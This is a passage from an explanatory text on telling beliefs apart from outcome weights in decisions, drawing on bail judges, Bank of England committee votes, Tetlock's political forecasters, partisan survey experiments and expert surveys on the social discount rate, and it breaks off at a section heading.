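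Rambachan suggests three ways to choose the restriction. An analyst can follow earlier research, use legal or social norms about what ought to matter, or try several restrictions and see whether the result changes. In New York City, the rules give judges no reason to treat a missed court date as worse when the defendant has prior convictions. If Marsh does so, she still errs by the standard of her legal mandate, but the error is one of preference, so a more accurate risk score would not correct it.

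The four versions in the table test this assumption only in part, because none of them lets a judge's weights depend on the defendant's criminal record or on whether he has missed court before. Letting the weights depend on every characteristic would not answer every objection either. A judge could then have a different threshold for every kind of defendant, and she would pass the test as long as the people she detained in each group could have been at least as risky as those she released.

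The records may omit some characteristics that affect a judge's weights. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances. Suppose a judge releases parents of young children because jailing them does more harm, and these parents also miss court more often. Her released defendants will then have a high failure rate even though she knows the risk. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore describe their results as evidence of mistakes given their assumptions about preferences.

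### How much of the regret comes from beliefs

If the exclusion restriction holds, a judge who fails the test has acted as if she held some wrong beliefs. The test does not determine her weights or the size of each belief error. All three judges in this table would make Marsh's decisions.

| Loss from a missed date ÷ loss from a needless detention | Believed odds ÷ true odds, no convictions | Believed odds ÷ true odds, with convictions |
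|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The three judges act the same way, as Baird and Nolan do. The first overestimates the risk for people with convictions, and the second underestimates it for people without them. Each is right about the other group. The third badly underestimates the risk for both groups but cares much more about missed court dates. If the reference ratio is nine, the third judge's regret comes entirely from her beliefs, while the first judge's beliefs and weights are both mistaken.

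We can still calculate a minimum for Marsh's regret. On the scale where a + b = 1, releasing people with an average risk of 30% adds at least 0.30 − t of regret per person if t is below 30%. Detaining people with an average risk of 25% adds at least t − 0.25 per person if t is above 25%. For any t between 25% and 30%, these two amounts add up to 0.05, and outside that range the total is larger. So for each pair of defendants, one from each group, Marsh's regret is at least 0.05 whatever her weights are. It may be much more if, for example, t is 10%, because releasing the first group alone then adds at least 0.20 per person.

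Rambachan and Ludwig use gaps of this kind to estimate lower bounds for the judges who failed the test before the correction. When race and age may affect the weights, mistakes affect at least 31% of the median judge's decisions. She loses as much from them as from a 9.9-point increase in the percentage of defendants who are released and miss court. When race and felony charge may affect the weights instead, the figures are 24% and 12.1 points.

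Rambachan and Ludwig calculate these losses using whatever weights make the judge's mistakes look least harmful, not a reference weight, so the losses are not the belief component defined earlier. They may also include the fourth kind of loss, which comes from choosing badly given one's own beliefs. For example, a judge who estimates every risk correctly but applies her threshold inconsistently at the end of a long shift can also fail the test.

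To judge whether an algorithm would do better, an analyst has to choose how much weight to give each kind of error. Rambachan simulated an algorithm replacing the judges who had failed the test, and compared the worst results compatible with the data. When he counted a needless detention as between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date, using the algorithm in every case either matched the judges or did worse. Using it only for the safest and riskiest defendants, where he had found the mistakes, never did worse than the judges at any weight he tried, and did up to 20% better at some.

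## Votes on a monetary policy committee

Unlike a court, which finds out whether a released defendant comes back, a central bank committee never finds out for certain which interest rate would have been right. But its members answer the same question on the same day after reading the same briefing, so an analyst can compare their judgments directly, which bail records don't allow.

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members. Five are senior executives of the Bank, called internal members, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer appoints four external members from outside it. Each member has one vote, and the Bank encourages members to choose the rate they think most likely to meet the inflation target. Between June 1997 and March 2009, at least one member voted against the majority at 64% of the 142 regular meetings.

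Earlier researchers had found that external members tended to vote for lower rates than internal members, and they attributed this to preferences. Hansen and McMahon (2011), in *How experts decide*, asked whether the two groups might also differ in the quality of their private information. They found significant differences in both preferences and information quality.

### A shared prior and a private signal

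*Estimating Bayesian Decision Problems with Heterogeneous Priors* (Hansen and McMahon, 2013) presents the simplest form of the model. At each meeting, members choose between two rates, one of which is right. (Members voted for three different rates at only seven of the 142 meetings.) A member loses θ if she wrongly votes for the lower rate and 1 − θ if she wrongly votes for the higher one. Her *b*/*a* is therefore θ/(1 − θ), and she is a hawk if her θ is above one half.

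All members start from the same *prior*, q, which is the probability that the higher rate is right given what everyone knows. Each then forms a private assessment, s. This could come from her own contacts or from her own way of reading the common data. It follows a normal distribution centred on 1 if the higher rate is right and on 0 if the lower one is. Its standard deviation, σ, measures how noisy her assessment is, so a smaller σ means more expertise. After combining the two by Bayes' rule, she votes for the higher rate when

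ln[q/(1 − q)] + (2s − 1)/(2σ²) + ln[θ/(1 − θ)] > 0.

This is the log-odds rule from the flood examples, with the belief term split into a shared part and a private part.

The table shows how often three members vote for the higher rate at different priors. Ashby considers it equally bad to set rates too low or too high. Brandt has equally good information but considers setting them too low twice as bad as setting them too high. Coyle weighs the two errors as Ashby does but has noisier information.

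| | θ/(1 − θ) | σ | Prior 25% | Prior 50% | Prior 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 1 | 1 | 11% | 50% | 89% |
| Brandt | 2 | 1 | 27% | 73% | 97% |
| Coyle | 1 | 2 | 1% | 50% | 99% |

Brandt votes for the higher rate more often than Ashby at every prior. Coyle votes for it less often than Ashby when the prior is low and more often when it is high, because her private assessments are less informative and she relies more on the prior. If the higher rate is right, an average private assessment adds 0.5 to Ashby's log-odds but only 0.125 to Coyle's, while a prior of 75% adds 1.10 to both. Hansen and McMahon call a difference like Brandt's a *shift* and one like Coyle's a *rotation*.

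An analyst who sees votes at only one prior may not be able to tell whether members differ in their preferences or their information. At a prior of 50%, Ashby and Coyle look the same. At 25%, Coyle's low rate of votes for an increase could also come from a dovish member with Ashby's information. The two explanations predict different votes as the prior changes, so variation in a shared prior identifies θ and σ, even for someone who decides alone. Hansen and McMahon simulated 200 decisions by one person, repeated the simulation 1,000 times, and generally recovered her θ and σ reliably when their measure of the prior was close enough to the true one.

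The same economic conditions affect all members' votes, so comparing the votes also helps separate preferences from information. A hawk votes for the higher rate more often than other members whichever rate is right, while a better-informed member does so more often when the higher rate is right and less often when it is wrong.

### Sensitivity and the criterion

Psychologists make a similar distinction in *signal detection theory*. In a typical experiment, a person listens for a faint tone and says whether she heard it. She scores a *hit* if she says yes when there was a tone and a *false alarm* if she says yes when there wasn't. Someone who says yes more readily gets more of both, so her hit rate alone doesn't show how well she hears.

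*Sensitivity*, written d′, combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. The *criterion* is how strongly the evidence must favour a tone before she says yes. In the committee model, a hit is a vote for the higher rate when that rate is right, and d′ is equal to 1/σ. With a prior of 50%, the three members would have these results:

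| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (log of the required evidence ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Brandt | 88% | 58% | 1.0 | −0.69 |
| Coyle | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0 |

Brandt's criterion of −0.69 means that she votes for the higher rate unless her private evidence favours the lower one by more than two to one. But her greater concern about inflation is not the only thing that could produce this criterion. For someone who follows the model, the criterion is

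−(ln[q/(1 − q)] + ln[θ/(1 − θ)]),

where q is the prior she actually uses.

Dunne weighs the two errors equally, but her odds that the higher rate is right are always twice her colleagues' odds. She starts from 40% when they start from 25%, and from 67% when they start from 50%. Her two terms add up to the same total as Brandt's, so she and Brandt act alike whatever the shared prior, as Baird and Nolan do.

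In a laboratory, the experimenter can announce how often the tone will occur and set the weights through payments, but the Bank of England's members have their own views of the probabilities and the weights. If Dunne's private view changed from month to month, it would enter the model as part of her private assessment. Because she leans the same way every time, her belief shows up in the model as a preference. Similarly, the test for economic forecasters cannot detect a constant error.

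### Measuring what everyone knew

An analyst can't observe the shared prior, so Hansen and McMahon (2010), in *What Do Outside Experts Bring To A Committee?*, used a Reuters survey of 30 to 50 economists at financial institutions in the City of London. Just before each meeting, Reuters asked the economists how likely the committee was to choose each possible rate. In one example, their average probability is 23.75% for a half-point rise and 71.25% for a quarter-point rise. Hansen and McMahon treat these as the two options, so the prior for the higher rate is 23.75/(23.75 + 71.25), or 25%. When the committee is unanimous, they also use the survey to identify the second option.

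The City economists surveyed predict what the committee will do, but estimating the model requires the probability that the higher rate is right. If they expect a hawkish committee, they will predict higher rates than they think the economy needs. This would distort the estimated weights of internal and external members in roughly the same way, so a finding that internal members are more hawkish than external members is more reliable than a finding that either group is neutral.

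In their main 2010 results, Hansen and McMahon also adjusted the survey figures using the committee's split of votes, so the prior depends partly on the votes they were trying to explain. They report that the results hold when they construct the prior in other ways. Hansen, McMahon and Velasco Rivera (2014), in *Preferences or private assessments on a monetary policy committee?*, instead estimated from the data how the prior relates to the survey and to interest-rate option prices. The survey was strongly related to the prior, and the option prices added little.

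### Which group knew more

The 2014 article, the published successor to this work, confirms that the groups differ in their information, but comparing it with the 2010 paper is awkward.

| | σ, internal | σ, external | θ, internal | θ, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and McMahon, 2010 | 1.72 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 2014 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

Internals are more hawkish than externals in both sets of estimates. The 2014 figures imply that internals consider setting rates too low 1.9 times as bad as setting them too high, while externals consider it about half as bad as setting them too high. But externals have more precise information in the 2010 estimates, while internals do in the 2014 estimates, with an estimated d′ of 2.6 against 1.9 for externals.

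A likely reason is that the two papers measure different things. The 2010 method infers expertise from how far members' votes depart from what the City expects. At a prior of 75%, it predicts that an internal member votes for the higher rate 98% of the time and an external member 75%. Hansen and McMahon say that externals have different information, which need not be better. The Bank's thinking may already have shaped the City's, in which case an internal member who understands the economy very well will still appear to be following the City's expectations.

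The 2014 method also uses the way votes move together. It treats the right interest rate at each meeting as an unknown that affects everyone's vote, and estimates the hit and false-alarm rates from the pattern of votes. It assumes that members' private assessments are independent once the right interest rate is fixed. But internal members manage the Bank's staff and work together every day, so they may make the same mistakes, and their agreement could then make them look more accurate than they are. An outside record of which decisions turned out well would help to distinguish shared mistakes from accuracy, but the estimates don't use one.

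Hansen and colleagues also compared members by age, whether they had a PhD, and whether they had been academics or worked in the private sector. They found no significant differences in preferences or expertise, and concluded that differing assessments of the economy drive most of the disagreement between such groups. But there were too few votes to estimate each member separately, so the model gives everyone in a group the same θ and σ. It therefore attributes any disagreement within a group to noise in private assessments, even if two academics, for example, have quite different preferences.

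### The cost of each difference

To calculate how much harm the differences do, we need reference weights for the two errors. Hansen and colleagues weight them equally, which fits the Bank's official target, under which inflation that is too high is as bad as inflation that is too low. They then ask how often members would choose the right rate.

With a prior of 50%, their 2014 estimates imply that one internal member is right 89% of the time and one external member 81%. Giving the external member the internals' weights would improve her record by only 0.2 percentage points. Giving her their precision would improve it by 8.5 points, almost the whole gap. (As with the Honolulu officials, whether a noisy assessment counts as a belief error depends on the choice of reference probability.)

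Weights matter more when a whole committee leans the same way. Suppose the prior is 25% and nine members vote independently using the same estimates.

| Weights | Precision | Committee chooses the right rate |
|---|---|---|
| External | External | 87% |
| Internal | External | 99% |
| External | Internal | 98% |
| Internal | Internal | 99.9% |

When the higher rate is right despite the low prior, each external member votes for it only about 49% of the time, so the majority often gets it wrong. A larger committee would not help, because extra votes cancel out the members' separate mistakes but not their shared lean. If the external members had either the internal members' weights or their precision, each would vote for the higher rate well over half the time, and the majority would nearly always be right. As with Okafor's decision to keep people at home, most of the loss occurs only when both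 weights and precision differ.

### Other reasons for a hawkish vote

The 2014 weights could come entirely from private priors. Members who weighed the two errors equally would cast the same votes if, whenever the shared information pointed to 50%, internals started from 65% and externals from 34%. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that θ and a private prior enter the voting rule in the same way, and that a member whose model of the economy usually implies that rates should be higher will look the same as one who dislikes inflation more. The 2010 paper therefore calls θ a member's "philosophy".

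University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes a similar confusion at the US Federal Reserve. Apparent differences in tolerance for inflation there often turn out to be differences in beliefs about how many jobs and how much output would be lost in bringing inflation down. Someone who expects those losses to be small will see less harm in an unnecessary rate rise. The weight she gives that outcome then depends on a prediction, as it does for an official who thinks a false alarm will make people ignore the next warning.

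The estimated preference gap also depends on the assumption about how members treat each other's votes. The figures so far assume *sincere* voting, in which each member votes as if her choice alone set the rate. A *strategic* member reasons that her vote changes the outcome only when the other eight split evenly, and that such a split is evidence about the economy. When Hansen and colleagues assume strategic voting, their estimates of θ are 0.54 for internals and 0.51 for externals. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.02, though it remains statistically significant. The estimates of σ don't change. The sincere-voting model predicted votes outside the estimation sample slightly better, with an average error 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points smaller, but this is fairly weak evidence for choosing between a large difference in preferences and almost none.

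Members may also care about how their votes look. In the 2010 estimates, externals had a θ of 0.49 in their first year and 0.29 afterwards, while the internals' θ barely changed. Experience may have changed the externals' priorities or their view of how the economy works, or they may have started out trying to appear tough on inflation. Hansen and McMahon (2011) suggest that such reputation building may be important in explaining how experts' policy choices change over time.

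Concern for reputation can also affect σ, because a member who wants to look well informed may vote against conventional wisdom more often than her information justifies. Hansen and McMahon compared new external members who had a reasonable chance of reappointment with those who served when an outside change had made it less likely. The estimated σ was more than three times as large for the second group. Some of the expertise that the 2010 paper attributes to external members may therefore reflect their efforts to keep their seats.

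## Forecasters whose stated probabilities may carry their values

A stated probability can reflect a person's values, even though asking for probabilities is the obvious way to avoid the mix of beliefs and outcome weights in votes, bail decisions and point forecasts. She may raise or lower the figure because an error in one direction would do more harm (*deliberate shading*). She may say something she doesn't believe because it praises her own side (an *expressive answer*). Or her wishes may have changed the belief itself, which she then reports honestly. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*.

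### The right mistake

In 2005 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published *Expert Political Judgment*, a study of how well experts predict politics and economics. It covered about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, on matters such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, *Forecasting Tournaments*, 2014). A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or growing stronger, and the expert rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, the experts barely beat someone who gives every outcome a one-in-three chance.

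Tetlock borrowed two labels for forecasters from an essay by Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things with one big idea, while "foxes" piece together many small ones. The foxes were more accurate, mainly because the hedgehogs overestimated the probability of change.

LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book *Expert Political Judgment* lists seven explanations that experts gave for their failed forecasts. Six concern the facts or the test: the question was badly posed, a freak event intervened, the outcome nearly happened, it will happen later, politics is unpredictable, or the expert was unlucky. The other concerns values, with the expert saying that it was the right mistake to make given the stakes.

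That defence can mean two different things. Suppose Varga gives a 50% chance of civil war in each of 20 countries, and war breaks out in five. She might mean that she believed 25% but doubled the figure because she considers a missed war three times as bad as a false alarm. In that case she made no belief error. Or she might mean that she did believe 50%, but that overestimating the risk does less harm than underestimating it. In that case she made a belief error and is asking for a lighter penalty.

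An analyst can adjust her score to suit either meaning. For the first, he triples the Brier penalty whenever a war occurs. Someone who believes p and states q then expects a penalty of

3p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is smallest at q = 3p/[3p + (1 − p)]. This is the formula for the fraction of an area to evacuate, with a missed event three times as bad as a needless action. With p at 25%, the best figure to state is 50%. The adjusted score is therefore no longer proper, since it rewards Varga for stating a probability she doesn't believe.

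For the second meaning, he needs a score that stays proper but counts some errors more heavily. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, describe a family of such scores. One of them weights each threshold t in proportion to (1 − t)², so that errors matter most to users who act at low probabilities. Multiplied by 12 to give round numbers, the penalty is

3(1 − q)⁴ if war comes, and 6q² − 8q³ + 3q⁴ if it doesn't.

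A forecaster loses 3 points for saying 0% before a war but only 1 point for saying 100% before a peaceful year. If the forecaster believes the probability of war is p and reports q, the slope of the expected penalty with respect to q is 12(1 − q)²(q − p). The expected penalty is therefore lowest at q = p, so the forecaster still does best by reporting their actual belief, even though the two errors are penalized unequally.

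Varga gave every country a 50% chance of war. She loses 3 × 0.5⁴ = 0.1875 for each of the five countries that had a war and 1.5 − 1 + 0.1875 = 0.6875 for each of the other 15. Her average loss over the 20 countries is 0.56. The table compares her with people who gave every country some other single figure.

| Stated probability | Brier score | Brier score, wars counted three times | Weighted proper score |
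|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| 50% (Varga) | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The plain Brier score rates 0% and 50% as equally bad. Both adjusted scores rate 50% as better, so the idea of a right mistake has some merit. But only the improper score ranks Varga above the forecaster who said 25%, and even under that score, a forecaster who says 75% does no better than the one who says 25%.

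These are simple illustrations, not Tetlock's own formulas. Merkle and Steyvers note that he considered many adjustments to the standard scores, and according to LeCompte, no logical correction for the direction of the errors removed the hedgehogs' deficit. One difficulty is that extreme optimists among the hedgehogs overpredicted change for the better, while extreme pessimists overpredicted change for the worse. An adjustment that forgives overpredicting bad outcomes does not improve the optimists' scores. The Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk Tetlock gave that year lists both a Dow Jones index of 36,000 and a global depression among the hedgehogs' failed predictions.

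The hedgehogs could have caught up, because changing the weights can change how forecasters rank. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions about world events. When they switched from the Brier score to a proper score that treats a false alarm as about three times as bad as a miss, the forecaster who had ranked sixth came first. With only ten people, one or two answers can move someone several places, so this result is weaker evidence about the average gap between two large groups.

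An analyst could go further and let every expert have her own weights. But experts who may choose their weights after the event can excuse any constant lean, as Keller could with her growth forecasts. Better evidence comes from parts of the record that a constant lean does not affect. If Varga triples her odds of war for every country, her ranking of the countries stays the same. Her stated probabilities no longer match how often wars occur, but she should be about as good as before at telling the countries that will have a war from those that won't. According to Collins, the foxes did better on both measures. Shading that varies from country to country could still produce this result, but an expert who makes this defense has to explain why the stakes varied that way.

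Hedgehogs and their defenders also argued that the questions were too hard, but adjusting for difficulty helped both groups, so the hedgehogs did not catch up. Partial credit for near misses helped hedgehogs more, because they had more misses, but closing the gap took implausibly large amounts of credit. Some experts said their job was to move markets or give journalists sound bites, and that they had never aimed at accuracy. If so, they were deliberately shading their forecasts for a reason unrelated to the harm from war. LeCompte reports that this motive was unrelated to both forecasting style and accuracy.

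Tetlock had promised his experts anonymity, so they had little to gain in public from shading their forecasts. They also had little to gain from accuracy, since the study had no formal competition with public winners and losers. The U.S. intelligence community sponsored such a competition from 2011 to 2013, a tournament scored with the Brier score. Tetlock and colleagues report very little overconfidence among forecasters in the winning team, about as little as among weather forecasters, as one would expect if competition discourages exaggeration. But these forecasters were different people from the experts Tetlock had studied before, and the team trained some of them and had many work together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the incentive.

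### Paying partisans for correct answers

A cleaner way to test whether people report what they believe is to pay a randomly chosen group of them for accuracy. Researchers have done this with voters, who often disagree about facts as well as policies. For example, Democrats and Republicans give different answers when asked whether inflation fell under President Reagan. A Democrat who says it didn't may believe that, or she may just not want to say anything good about Reagan.

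Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, ran two experiments to tell these apart. In the first, a control group answered factual questions about politics without any reward, and a second group answered the same questions for a chance to win an Amazon gift card in a raffle, with each person's chances depending on how many answers they got right (Marginal Revolution, *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay*, 2013). In the second, people could also earn a smaller reward for admitting that they didn't know (Priceonomics).

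Rewarding "don't know" can have an effect that rewarding correct answers cannot. Suppose a question has four possible answers, a correct answer pays $1, and a respondent gets 10 cents' worth of pleasure from giving the answer that suits her party.

| Respondent | Party's answer | Best other answer | What she does when paid $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the party's answer has a 20% chance and another has 60% | 20 + 10 = 30 cents | 60 cents | Gives the other answer |
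| Has no idea, so 25% for each | 25 + 10 = 35 cents | 25 cents | Gives the party's answer |

Without payment, both give the party's answer. Paying for correct answers leads the first to reveal the belief she was hiding. The second has no belief to reveal, so however much a correct answer pays, the party's answer is as good a guess as any other, and she gets 10 cents' worth of enjoyment from giving it. She will stop giving it only if "don't know" pays more than 35 cents. A survey that rewards only correct answers will therefore record a partisan gap among people who hold no view.

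Bullock and colleagues found that small payments for correct and "don't know" answers sharply reduced the gap between the parties' responses. They conclude that the apparent gap in factual beliefs "may be more illusory than real". They also found that Americans know little about politics but often recognise that they don't know.

The result does not cleanly separate expression from belief. Some of the gap that remained may still be expression, because a few cents or a raffle ticket won't move a respondent who would pay $5 not to credit Reagan with anything. Belief may also account for some of the gap that vanished. A review article, *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, distinguishes beliefs that people already hold from answers they construct on the spot. Someone who has never thought about inflation in the 1980s may work out an answer from her opinion of Reagan. If money makes her stop and remember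 what her parents said about prices, the payment has changed her belief, though the analyst thinks it revealed one she already held.

The experiments also don't measure how much Tetlock's experts were cheering for a side. A voter loses nothing by giving up her answer about Reagan when she is offered money for a correct one, but an expert may have built a career on hers. Paying for correct answers also requires knowing what they are. Bullock and colleagues could check answers at once because they asked about matters already on record. A forecaster who wants a certain policy, including one who forecasts AI risk, may be stating probabilities that nobody can check for decades.

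### Payment when the forecaster has a stake

Even a proper scoring rule doesn't stop someone from misreporting if she values the reward more in one outcome than in the other. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, works out the size of the distortion for a score that pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. Let g₁ be how much the prize adds to her utility if the event happens, and g₀ how much it adds if the event doesn't happen. Her best report satisfies

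stated odds = believed odds × g₁/g₀.

Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both think the Democratic candidate has a 50% chance of winning an election. An analyst pays them for accuracy, but each would enjoy the prize one and a half times as much if their own side won. The Democrat then does best by reporting odds of 1.5 to 1, or 60%, and the Republican by reporting 40%. The analyst records a 20-point disagreement even though their beliefs are the same.

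Tsakas doesn't try to recover the beliefs. He adds one question that shows whether a person has misreported, and in which direction. It needs an act that the researcher controls and that everyone agrees would make the event more likely, such as a donation to the Democratic campaign. The respondent chooses between two lotteries, each decided by a fair coin:

- In lottery A, she gets the prize and the campaign gets the donation, or neither happens.
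- In lottery B, she gets the prize or the campaign gets the donation, but never both.

The donation has a 50% chance of going ahead in either lottery, so she can't help her candidate by choosing one over the other. All she can choose is whether the prize comes with a donation or without one. Let μ be her probability of a Democratic win without the donation and μ̂ her probability with it. Winning the prize is worth μ̂g₁ + (1 − μ̂)g₀ to her in lottery A and μg₁ + (1 − μ)g₀ in lottery B. The difference is

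(μ̂ − μ)(g₁ − g₀).

Since the donation helps, μ̂ is larger than μ, and she prefers A exactly when g₁ is larger than g₀. By the formula for her stated odds, this is also exactly when her reported probability is too high. If she prefers B, it is too low, and if she is indifferent, it is accurate.

The Democrat would choose A and the Republican B. The analyst would learn that the Democrat's probability is below 60% and the Republican's is above 40%, so their real disagreement is smaller than 20 points. They could still disagree, since they would make these same choices if the Democrat believed 59% and the Republican 41%.

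The test also relies on people noticing very small differences. Suppose the prize is $10, worth $10 to the Democrat if her candidate loses and $15 if he wins, and the donation raises his chances by one percentage point. Lottery A is then worth only two and a half cents more to her (half of 0.01 × $5). With differences this small, many respondents might choose more or less at random. A prize of $10,000 would raise the difference to $25, but few researchers could afford that, and a donation large enough to move a national election by a point would cost even more. Respondents might also care about the donation itself, and Tsakas warns that the researcher has to choose an act that affects the respondent only by changing the chances of the event.

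The test can also miss expressive answers. Tsakas mentions cheerleading as one reason people misreport and treats it, like the others, as a kind of stake in the outcome, but his theorem covers only how much the prize is worth in each state. Someone may raise her stated probability that her candidate will win because she enjoys *saying* so, while valuing the prize the same whoever wins. She will be indifferent between the two lotteries, so the test will wrongly classify her answer as truthful. To detect the exaggeration, a researcher would have to raise the payment for accuracy and see whether her stated probability falls.

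### When values change the belief

In motivated reasoning, unlike in the cases so far, people say what they believe, but their wishes or fears have distorted the belief. Mercer, another county official, dreads being blamed for a needless evacuation. When a gauge reading starts to rise, she remembers the time the gauge malfunctioned, and when a forecaster sounds worried, she remembers his last false alarm. She ends up believing the chance of a flood is 3%, although the evidence supports 20%.

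Suppose her outcome weights are the reference weights, with a missed flood 19 times as bad as a needless evacuation. She then keeps people at home, as Ruiz did, and her whole regret of 3 units counts as belief error. But if she had cared less about blame, she would have read the gauge correctly and ordered the evacuation. The split correctly shows which of her inputs was wrong, but not why. Better information, the usual remedy for a belief error, may therefore fail, because she can explain away the new forecast as she did the old one.

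LeCompte reports that Tetlock's experts held evidence against their views to a higher standard than evidence for them, and that hedgehogs did this more than foxes. Tetlock also measured how much the experts revised their opinions once the outcome of a forecast was known, as a share of the revision that Bayes' theorem required.

| | After a correct forecast | After a wrong forecast |
|---|---|---|
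| Hedgehogs | 80% | 19% |
| Foxes | 60% | 59% |

Deliberate shading explains this pattern poorly. A constant outcome weight cancels out of a change in log-odds, as it did when Adler reacted to the river gauge, so it shouldn't make someone accept good news about her theory and ignore bad news. It seems more likely that most hedgehogs had not changed their minds than that they were hiding doubts, because they had been promised anonymity. It is less clear whether their values were responsible. A hedgehog may hold on to a theory because he wants it to be true, because he likes being right, or because it is the only one he knows well. Only the first reason has much to do with how he weighs the outcomes.

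Whether people believe what they say matters in practice. Most people describe themselves as better drivers than their average peer, and Tsakas points out that an insurer needs to know whether they mean it. Boasting alone doesn't make a driver more dangerous, but a driver who believes the claim may take more risks on the road. Payments for accuracy can help identify drivers who are only boasting. They would help less with drivers who believe the claim, or with Mercer, who would state 3% and happily bet on it.

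To detect motivated reasoning, a researcher has to change what people want before they see the evidence. She could give a randomly chosen half of a group a reason to hope for one outcome, show everyone the same facts, and then pay them all for accurate probabilities. If the two halves gave probabilities that differed by more than the stake itself could explain, their wishes would have affected their beliefs. This is feasible with students and a made-up court case, but much harder with an expert who chose a side 30 years ago and has interpreted the evidence from that side ever since.

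## Economists asked separately for forecasts and values

The most direct way to distinguish a person's forecasts from her values is to ask about each separately. Economists have asked one another such questions about the *social discount rate*, which governments use to decide how much to spend now for benefits many years away.

The discount rate is the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year it is delayed, so small differences in the rate matter over a century. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) contrasts two well-known rates from climate economics. At the 1.4% in Nicholas Stern's review, preventing $1 million of damage in 100 years justifies spending about $249,000 today. At William Nordhaus's 4.5%, it justifies only about $12,000. In 2001 Martin Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists for the right rate and got answers from −3% to 27%, but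 he didn't ask for their reasons.

### The Ramsey rule

Many governments base their rate on a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1928:

discount rate = δ + η × g.

Here δ is *pure time preference*, the rate at which well-being counts for less each year simply because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. A person who dislikes inequality between generations will therefore choose a high η. If the economy is growing, this makes her spend less on the future, because people then will be richer.

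The formula follows from these definitions. A dollar in year t is worth e^(−δt) × (C_t/C_0)^(−η) times as much as a dollar now, where C is consumption per person. If consumption grows at rate g, C_t/C_0 is e^(gt), and the expression becomes e^(−(δ + ηg)t).

| | δ | η | g | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iqbal | 1.5% | 1 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Jansen | 0% | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Moreau | 0% | 1 | 1% | 1% |
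| Strand | 1% | 1 | 2% | 3% |

Iqbal and Jansen recommend the same rate for different reasons. Iqbal expects slow growth, while Jansen gives no priority to people who live earlier. If better information led both to forecast 2% growth, Jansen would still recommend 2% but Iqbal would move to 3.5%, revealing a disagreement that had been hidden. The same information would lead Moreau and Jansen to recommend the same rate, because they differ only in their forecasts. It would not resolve the disagreement between Jansen and Strand, who already agree about growth and differ only in their time preference.

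Other differences are harder to divide, because the formula multiplies a value, η, by a forecast of growth. Someone whose δ is also zero, but who has an η of 2 and expects 2% growth, would recommend 4%, three points more than Moreau. As with regret, the split depends on the order. The difference in growth forecasts accounts for one of the three points if we change Moreau's forecast first, and for two if we change her η first.

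### What the experts answered

Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 people who had published on discounting since 2000, nearly all in leading economics journals. They asked for δ, η, and forecasts of growth and the risk-free interest rate over more than a century. They also asked what rate each expert would recommend for a global public project, and how much weight a government should give to justice towards future generations rather than to market returns. They did not mention the Ramsey rule, so nobody had a reason to make the numbers fit it. Of the 197 experts whose responses they used, 185 gave figures. *Towards a representative social cost of carbon* (2024) describes their survey as the only known study to consider δ and η together.

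Growth is treated as a forecast, and δ and η as values, because in 100 years people will know how fast consumption grew but may still disagree about δ and η. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Some experts include the risk of human extinction in δ, since there is less reason to save for people who may never exist. An expert who answers 0.2% for this reason is predicting a 0.2% chance of extinction each year, or about 18% over a century, and may have no preference for earlier generations. Growth can also depend on values if it includes things without a market price, such as clean air.

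The table shows the spread of the answers. Its last column gives the share of variance in recommended rates that each answer accounts for by itself, calculated by squaring the correlations in the working-paper version (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2015).

| | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Range | Share of variance in recommended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time preference (δ) | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.5 | 0 to 8% | 10% |
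| Inequality aversion (η) | 1 | 1.35 | 0.85 | 0 to 5 | under 1% |
| Growth (g) | 1.6% | 1.7% | 0.9 | −2 to 5% | 15% |
| Interest rate | 2% | 2.4% | 1.3 | 0 to 6% | 16% |
| Weight on justice | 70% | 62% | 29 | 0 to 100% | 17% |
| δ + ηg, from each expert's own answers | 3% | 3.5% | 3.5 | −2 to 26% | 12% |
| Recommended rate | 2% | 2.3% | 1.6 | 0 to 10% | – |

The shares overlap, so they can't be added, and a few extreme answers may have affected them. Even so, neither forecasts nor values account for much of the disagreement. The growth forecast alone accounts for slightly more of it than the full Ramsey sum does. This is possible because η has a large effect on the sum but almost none on what the experts recommended.

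Experts who forecast higher growth also tended to choose a higher δ (the correlation is 0.36), and those who gave more weight to justice tended to forecast lower growth (−0.20). The Ramsey rule doesn't require either link. Concern for future generations may make people more pessimistic about growth, as in motivated reasoning, or people who expect future generations to be poorer may come to care more about justice towards them. So even when forecasts and values are asked for separately, one may have influenced the other.

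### Recommendations that don't follow from the ingredients

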